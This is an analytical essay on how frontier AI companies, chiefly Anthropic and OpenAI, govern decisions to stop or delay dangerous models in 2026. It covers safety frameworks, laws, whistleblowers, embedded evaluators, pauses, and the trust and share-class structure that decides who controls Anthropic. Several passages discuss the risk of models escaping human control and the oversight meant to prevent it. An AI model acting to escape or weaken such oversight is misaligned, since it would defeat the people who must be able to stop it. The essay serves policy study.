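OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google's reviewers may consider competitors' models too.

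OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it may lower its safeguards. Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals before it has to delay, so it is free to continue when nobody knows what competitors are building, which is most of the time.

These clauses are realistic about misuse. A terrorist needs only one model, so if a badly protected one is already on sale, withholding an equally capable model prevents little harm and costs the careful company money it could have spent on safety research.

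The reasoning is much weaker for models that might escape human control. Suppose five companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%, and each company that stops lowers it by nearly one percentage point. A rival's recklessness does not make a company's own model safer. The clauses should therefore apply only to misuse, but Anthropic's covers catastrophic risk in general, and OpenAI's extends to AI that improves itself.

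Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower every company's standards over time. The clauses also give executives a reason to overestimate their rivals, because executives can excuse a release by forecasting that a competitor is about to catch up, and such a forecast is hard to disprove.

Anthropic's policy helps guard against this by requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. Directors get a vote in the cases where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. However, the policy does not say who decides whether a comparison played a major role, and the executives who rely on the comparison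 are also the people who would have to tell the directors about it.

### Laws that hold companies to their frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI expected to lose about $1.6 million an hour in 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal less than 40 minutes of its losses. A finding that the company had violated its framework might hurt it more than the fine, especially in a later lawsuit.

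The law also leaves the contents largely to the company. A developer can change a commitment it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise in the policy would therefore not necessarily break the law.

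In September 2026, leading AI companies made further promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight by signing a White House accord. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

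In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for stricter laws that would require risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators, and limit the speed of development. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough. A court can award damages only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no company to pay them.

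### Employees who report a broken promise

Regulators and directors can enforce a framework only if someone tells them the company has broken it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. An engineer on an ordinary product team may not be covered.

Anthropic's own rules let all staff report a suspected breach anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a serious safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, which would rule out terms like those OpenAI dropped in 2024.

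Protections for employees who report breaches lost some of their value when Anthropic revised the policy. Under the old rules, an employee could report that the company was training a model without the required safeguards. Now the company may be complying if it publishes its reasons for accepting the risk. An employee can still report a misleading Risk Report, but one who only thinks the model is too dangerous has no breach to report.

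### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators depend less on a company than its staff do. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

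The evaluators could help most early in a stop decision, by noticing a danger and reporting it. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records and no product deadline might have understood what the company's agents were doing in 2026 sooner than its engineers did. Evaluators also have no company shares to protect, and they can publish a warning that executives would prefer to keep from the board.

Outside evaluators still cannot order a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose eventually giving an outside supervisor that authority, first by contract and later by law. Until then, an evaluator's influence depends on whether directors, customers or the public react to a warning. The companies invited the evaluators and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. To protect them, a board could have their reports sent straight to the directors and require executives to get its approval before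 ending the evaluators' access.

### A pause that any employee can start

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes letting technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger an emergency pause. The plan is for an AI project run by the US government, but most of it would also work in a company. The project would define in advance the risks that require a halt, and developers would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Staff would have to report worrying abilities well before a model reached the level that required a pause.

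She also wants dissenters to have an emergency channel to the leadership and a representative who argues their case while they stay anonymous. She models the channel on a US intelligence system for urgent warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

The main objection to staff-triggered pauses is false alarms. If a company had 2,000 technical employees and each had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, it would face about 20 unnecessary pauses. The company would lose more than a third of the year if each pause lasted a week, but only 80 hours, or about 1% of the year, if each lasted four hours. The automatic pause should therefore be short and affect only the training run or internal system in question.

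The rule for restarting matters just as much. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, before every important decision, who objected, how the company answered and who overruled the objection. Applied to a pause, this would require a named executive to give written reasons before work resumed. An executive who can now let a risky training run continue by doing nothing would have to take personal responsibility for continuing it. But the employee still couldn't keep the model stopped after those first few hours without an order from the chief executive or the board.

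## Anthropic's withheld model and delayed training run, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release, refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, and delayed training a new model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy apparently required none of these decisions, so each depended on what the company's executives were willing to do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

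On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally because it was too good at hacking. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The model could also write programs that exploited such flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

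This warning was unusually clear because counting working exploits is much easier than judging whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's own researchers had run the tests, so the executives could get the results from their own staff.

Anthropic announced the decision in the company's name and did not credit the board or a particular executive. The system card, a technical report accompanying the model, states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The executives were using their ordinary authority over products and could have reversed the decision just as freely.

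Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February, so the decision to withhold the model did not stop them from using it to help build its successors.

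To carry out the decision, Anthropic had to control who could log in, and it did not fully succeed. Bloomberg reported later in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating. A company that shares a dangerous model with dozens of partners depends on the security of all of them.

The defenders' head start was short. On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse, so customers could not freely use all the hacking abilities the institute had measured. Still, Anthropic could no longer keep this level of ability from the public by holding back its own model.

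Anthropic probably gave up little revenue in those 16 days. In April its sales were running at about $30 billion a year. If a general release would have raised them by a tenth, which is only a guess, the company lost about $8 million a day, or roughly $130 million before GPT-5.5 appeared. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic was still earning some money from Glasswing partners, who had to pay five times the price of Opus 4.6 once they used up their free allowance. The high price also suggests that the model was expensive to run. Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to offer it to everyone without slowing down its other products, in which case withholding it also helped the business.

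The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will act on a specific danger they can measure. It is much weaker evidence of how they would behave if acting were expensive, because the partners kept using the model, the company's sales were growing very fast and nobody with power over Anthropic objected strongly.

### The Pentagon and the limits on military use

Anthropic did face a powerful opponent in the US Department of Defense. In July 2025 the department gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude, its family of models, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

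On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. They also said they might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct what companies produce. In *AI #156 Part 1* (2026), written before the deadline, Mowshowitz thought that losing the contract would be "no big deal" for Anthropic but that the label would be very damaging, including to the military. He compared the label to the treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

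Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Google reached one in April.

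The early steps of a stop decision were easy here, and the difficulty came afterwards, with the government's reaction. Amodei knew what the Pentagon wanted, he had the authority to refuse, and his engineers only had to leave the existing limits in place.

Anthropic sued in March, in two courts, because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation before her. She found it likely that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether the government may treat a company this way. Nolan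 (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among its business risks when it applied to sell shares to the public in October.

The contract was worth at most about 1.4% of Anthropic's annual sales, which were running at roughly $14 billion in February. The designation was a far bigger threat. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The amount of business Anthropic lost is unknown, but its sales still grew quickly, reaching $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Some customers rewarded the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after the designation.

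Anthropic's executives kept a restriction in place under pressure from a government that was also a very large customer, and they accepted a serious risk in doing so. This is the best evidence in the company's record that its leaders can withstand outside pressure.

Stopping a model would be a different test, however, because Anthropic kept selling Claude to everyone else during the dispute. Its researchers continued their projects, its investors still owned part of a fast-growing company, and many outsiders admired the refusal. If Anthropic withdrew Claude because it was dangerous, every customer would lose access, and staff and investors would have as much reason to object as the government.

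The dispute also showed that governments can exert pressure that OpenAI's directors did not face in 2023. Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, but it could not forbid other companies to deal with OpenAI. A government that wanted a withheld model could threaten to forbid such dealings or try to order the company to supply the model, and directors' secure seats would be little protection against either.

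### The terms of the November delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had on its own postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Because pretraining is the first large stage of training, the delay did not interrupt a run already under way.

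Anthropic wanted the extra time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he also said the company would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

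At the same time, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning, and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The summary in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

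| Measure | What Anthropic gave up | What it could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Starting to pretrain its next model before January | All its other research and development |
| Staff moves | The work of over 100 people on more capable models | The same work with the remaining staff |
| 14-day wait | Immediate use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Using the new model for other work, and older models for capabilities research |
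| Release pause | General sales of new advanced models | Sales of all its current models |

The release pause could be the most expensive of these measures because it directly postpones sales. Its cost depends on whether Anthropic had a finished model that it could otherwise have sold. The scope of the pause is less clear than that of the other measures, because *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (ABC News and Lotz, 2026) describes the delay in training but doesn't mention a pause in releases.

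Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a much higher bar than evidence that one model is dangerous.

The warning behind the delay was also more general than the one about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could provide at the time. A few weeks earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did in late 2025, so the people responsible for safety have about half as long to keep up.

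### How investors reacted

Investors may have known about the delay a month before the essay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that day that the filing disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. Anthropic delayed the training to guard against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The filing also warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic relative to its competitors and affect its revenue.

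This is probably the same delay. The length and main reason match, although the filing came out before the month training had been due to start. If so, people who bought shares on 19 November had been told about the delay. They still paid $83 a share, and Anthropic raised $81 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering.

The shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay. Some buyers may have been reacting to other news, but investors clearly did not punish Anthropic for the announcement. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 had feared for the value of their equity, a worry Anthropic's staff did not have that day.

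A longer delay might be received differently. Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, which the company expects to pay for largely by selling better models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. That plan has room for a six-week delay but not an indefinite one.

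### Whether the delay was cheap

Much of the suspicion about Anthropic's motives dates from September, when Amodei had asked the industry to slow down but had not yet announced a delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that Amodei's call might be sincere but thought the leading companies would also benefit from time to deal with problems that rapid model advances had caused them.

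These arguments work better against the September proposal than against the November delay. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead, but it loses some of that lead if it slows down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead.

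Mowshowitz had also concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. This was slightly too pessimistic, since the November measures went somewhat further. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes a company that sometimes makes substantial sacrifices for safety and at other times deeply disappoints him. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon supports this claim, but Mythos Preview is only weak evidence for it.

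Publicity could still have offset some of the cost. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. By his account, a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire. He sees this as a way to make rivals more careful, and it may well be, but it also means that a moderate sacrifice for safety can benefit the company commercially.

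The strongest objection is that the delay achieves little. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. By January, Anthropic's researchers will know more about how to train the model, so the later run can recover much of the lost time.

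Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. It would then put off full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. The wait affects every new frontier model, while the training delay affects only one.

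In his essay, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted hardly interferes with its plans. If the company trained a new frontier model every three months, that wait would keep the latest one out of capabilities research about 15% of the time, whereas a 90-day wait would keep it out almost all the time.

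Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay that outcome by 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do. Anyone who shares his view of the danger should agree that the November measures were far too small. They are easier to defend for someone who, like Amodei, thinks careful work can make the risk very small.

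The delay was a real concession in the race with other companies, but it did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. A company can fall six weeks behind a rival while the technology as a whole is barely delayed.

### What outsiders cannot check

The delay is as long as Amodei says only if Anthropic would otherwise have started the run in November. A commenter called Archimedes raised this point on the forum LessWrong, under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training. In that case, Amodei would have been describing a normal gap between runs as a sacrifice.

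A shortage of computing power could have had the same effect. Pretraining occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers. If it did not have enough for both in November, it gave up little by waiting until January. Even if it did have enough, it could have used the freed chips for other research or for paying customers.

Other commenters found a fake pause unlikely. One argued that Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain, and another that an employee would expose it. A third pointed to the staff moves, which are hard to explain as part of a normal training cycle. The moves are the best evidence of good faith among the November measures, since researchers who stop improving a model for months cannot simply make up the time later. But outsiders do not know how many people still work on making the models more capable, or whether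 the 100 who moved will return to their old teams in January.

The 14-day wait would be harder to police. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when a model's training has ended. It would also have to decide whether an engineer who uses the new model to speed up ordinary programming is doing research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. The METR evaluators inside Anthropic could examine the original timetable, chip use, and the logs of who used a new model and for what. Their report on those records would be far more useful than another essay by Amodei.

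## Anthropic's trust, founders and stock market listing

Anthropic's executives made the stop decisions of 2026 themselves, and no internal dispute over them has become public. Those decisions therefore don't show who would win if Anthropic's leaders disagreed about a model. The rules for such a dispute changed in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering totaled about $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares. The buyers got almost no say in how the company is run, because a trust picks four of the seven directors and the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else.

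### The trust and the directors it picks

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust because, as it pointed out, being a public benefit corporation does not make its directors accountable to anyone except stockholders. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special share, called Class T, that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They gained this power gradually. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers described a plan for the trustees to start by electing one of the five directors.

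Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders helped choose the first trustees. He quotes Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas and calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five trustee seats were filled in late October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz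 thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

The trust's directors also come mostly from business. They are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In early October, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

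When one of the trust's four board seats is empty, the board has three directors from the trust and three others, so it can split evenly. The charter in force before the listing had the chief executive break ties. If Anthropic kept that rule, the trust has a working majority only while all four of its seats are filled.

The trustees cannot order a halt themselves. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, is therefore misleading when it says the trust can stop company decisions. The trust does receive advance notice of a few major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It also has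 a say over some Risk Reports, but only under Anthropic's voluntary policy. A trustee who wanted to stop a model would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them.

The role of Anthropic's board is also less clearly defined than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to Anthropic's board. Delaware law gives the directors authority over the whole business, so they can still intervene, but only if they find out about the model and decide to act.

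### What each class of share votes on

Anthropic described five share classes in its October prospectus and kept the same structure in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters and three directors, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
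| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters and three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Four directors | No |

Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. It told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They paid $83 a share anyway, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had estimated two days earlier.

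The founders vote their special share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a disagreement among the founders would leave the decision to public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so new shareholders would need longer to replace it.

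Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Dario Amodei can also vote the shares held by two charities.

### Who can end the trust's powers

Published accounts disagree about this, partly because they describe the situation at different times. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not fully disclosed. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard Law paper that says a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The paper treats this as an advantage over OpenAI's structure because it gives investors a way out if the trust harms the business.

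In October loops searched the company's charter and found no clause that let stockholders override the trust. The trust's share could become an ordinary one only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock consented. He concluded that any way of abolishing the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus on 26 October.

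Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. His reading is the best guide to the position since the listing, and it explains why Anthropic gave its employees a class of stock that carries votes on a few matters but no financial rights. On his reading, neither group can do it alone. Public shareholders cannot overrule the trust on their own either, because they have less than half of the general vote and the business partners have no vote to add. The June account of a supermajority of "investors" therefore describes the listed company poorly.

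The size of the majority required among employees matters because a staff divided over a dangerous model might reach a simple majority but fall short of two thirds. The letter of November 2023 at OpenAI would have met almost any threshold, since 97% of the staff signed it.

Anthropic has in effect given employees with a large stake in its profits a formal role in overruling the body that is supposed to protect its mission, but they can exercise it only if the founders agree.

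### What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

Anthropic told investors on the first page of its prospectus that its directors must weigh interests other than stockholders' financial ones. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of the possible cost of safety measures. Such warnings make it harder for investors to win a lawsuit if the company later stops a model, because they bought the stock knowing that the company might put something else ahead of their returns.

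But the listing made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. Stockholders in a private company need a 2% stake to sue, which was worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's funding round in May. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or roughly 24,000 shares at the offering price. Thousands of investors could probably meet that requirement, though the law would still favour the directors.

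The filing's tone disappointed Mowshowitz. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document checked by lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what the executives would do. But investors who relied on it could reasonably complain about a stop much longer than Anthropic had prepared them for.

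### Revenue, losses and computing commitments

Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. Mowshowitz, using a slightly lower early figure, still considered growth of 45% in three months weak. A company that investors judge by this standard can disappoint them just by delaying a model they expected to bring growth, even if it loses no sales.

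Anthropic's reported losses look worse than they are. It lost about $80 billion on paper in the first half of the year, mostly because its rising share price increased the value of notes that convert into stock. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, as Fortune reported in November.

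The computing commitments create more serious pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Committed infrastructure spending totals $900.9 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic can nevertheless afford a fairly long stop. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised another $91.6 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same time, bringing the total to about $249 billion before fees. If Anthropic stopped selling every model for six months and its costs stayed at their third-quarter level, it would use about $35 billion, or 14% of this money. Its costs will rise as the new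 computing contracts begin, so a stop in 2028 would be much more expensive than one now.

The partners' contracts could make a stop even more expensive. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how long sales would have to stop before it lost the money. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter, but notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. These companies have no votes, but Microsoft helped defeat OpenAI's directors in 2023 without having any.

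### If the chief executive wants to stop and shareholders object

Suppose tests show a new Claude model giving real help to people who want to make biological weapons, and Amodei withholds it for a year. He can do this on his own authority, as Anthropic's executives apparently did with Claude Mythos Preview. The share price then falls by a third, and several large funds demand that he release the model.

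The funds could propose a shareholder resolution, but the founders would defeat it with their 50.1%. The funds could not elect new directors either, because the founders' share decides three seats and the trust fills the other four. Selling their shares would hurt the founders and employees but remove nobody from office. A lawsuit would take years and would probably fail.

Amodei's position depends much more on his co-founders. Four of the seven can control the special share. If he had only three on his side and the others could not agree on an alternative, the special share would follow the Class A vote, and the funds might win the three seats, still one short of a majority of a full board.

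The four directors from the trust could reverse Amodei's order or dismiss him. They might do so if they thought a year's delay would ruin Anthropic and leave it unable to pursue its mission. The trust could then remove them, but only if the trustees shared Amodei's view of the danger. Since no shareholder can compel the directors to act, a decision by Amodei to stop would most likely hold as long as his colleagues supported it. His position is considerably stronger than Sam Altman's, because Altman has no founders' share to protect him and OpenAI's nonprofit can replace every director.

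### If the trust's directors want to stop and the founders object

If the test results were the same but Amodei believed the safeguards were good enough and wanted to release the model, the directors would have to hear about the dispute before they could intervene. Narasimhan and Liddell might learn of it through the safety and risk committee, but both made their careers in other fields and would rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the results.

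If all four of the trust's seats are filled and all four directors agree, they can order the stop by four votes to three. If one seat is empty, the vote would be tied at three each, and the chief executive may be able to break the tie in his own favour. If one of the four directors has doubts and votes against the stop, the founders would win by four votes to three.

If the order passes, Amodei could obey it, or he could delay and dispute the tests. The four directors could dismiss him, and the founders' 50.1% would not help him, because it gives them no power over the trust's directors. Directors of an ordinary founder-controlled company do not have this protection. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg could replace a board that tried the same thing.

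The founders would then have to win over the trustees or overrule them. They might persuade the trustees that the directors had made a mistake, and the trustees could remove the directors. Or they could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. The employees would have a lot of money at stake and could see from the share price, minute by minute, what the stop was costing. They would also know the founders far better than they know Hastings or Narasimhan. OpenAI's staff had to risk their jobs to bring back their chief executive in 2023, but Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders without taking that risk.

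Employees could also help keep the stop in place. The founders cannot overrule the trust without them, and many of them joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution. If directors quickly showed the staff convincing test results, enough employees might side with them to block the founders. The founders could still threaten to leave and take their best researchers with them, which no class of share can prevent. I expect the founders would win most disputes in which the evidence was uncertain, but would struggle to win one in which it was clear.

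### Whether founder control protects safety decisions

Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their special share is meant to let them act on that mission without fear of the market. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the share as insulating the company's leaders from market forces. The founders refused the Pentagon and delayed a training run before or soon after the listing, which is some reason to trust them. They also understand the technology better than any outside director.

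The founders' finances may also make a costly stop somewhat easier for them to accept, since they plan to keep only a small part of their stake in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of this equity. The special share would let them keep control even if they gave away 98%.

The usual objection to unequal voting rights is that they also protect founders who make bad decisions. People who control a company without owning much of it lose relatively little from their mistakes, and nobody can remove them. Lichtenberg cites figures on investor returns from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class lagged slightly. These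 figures seem to answer the objection for investors, but they don't measure safety, and a founder who gambles with other people's safety may do very well for shareholders until an accident happens.

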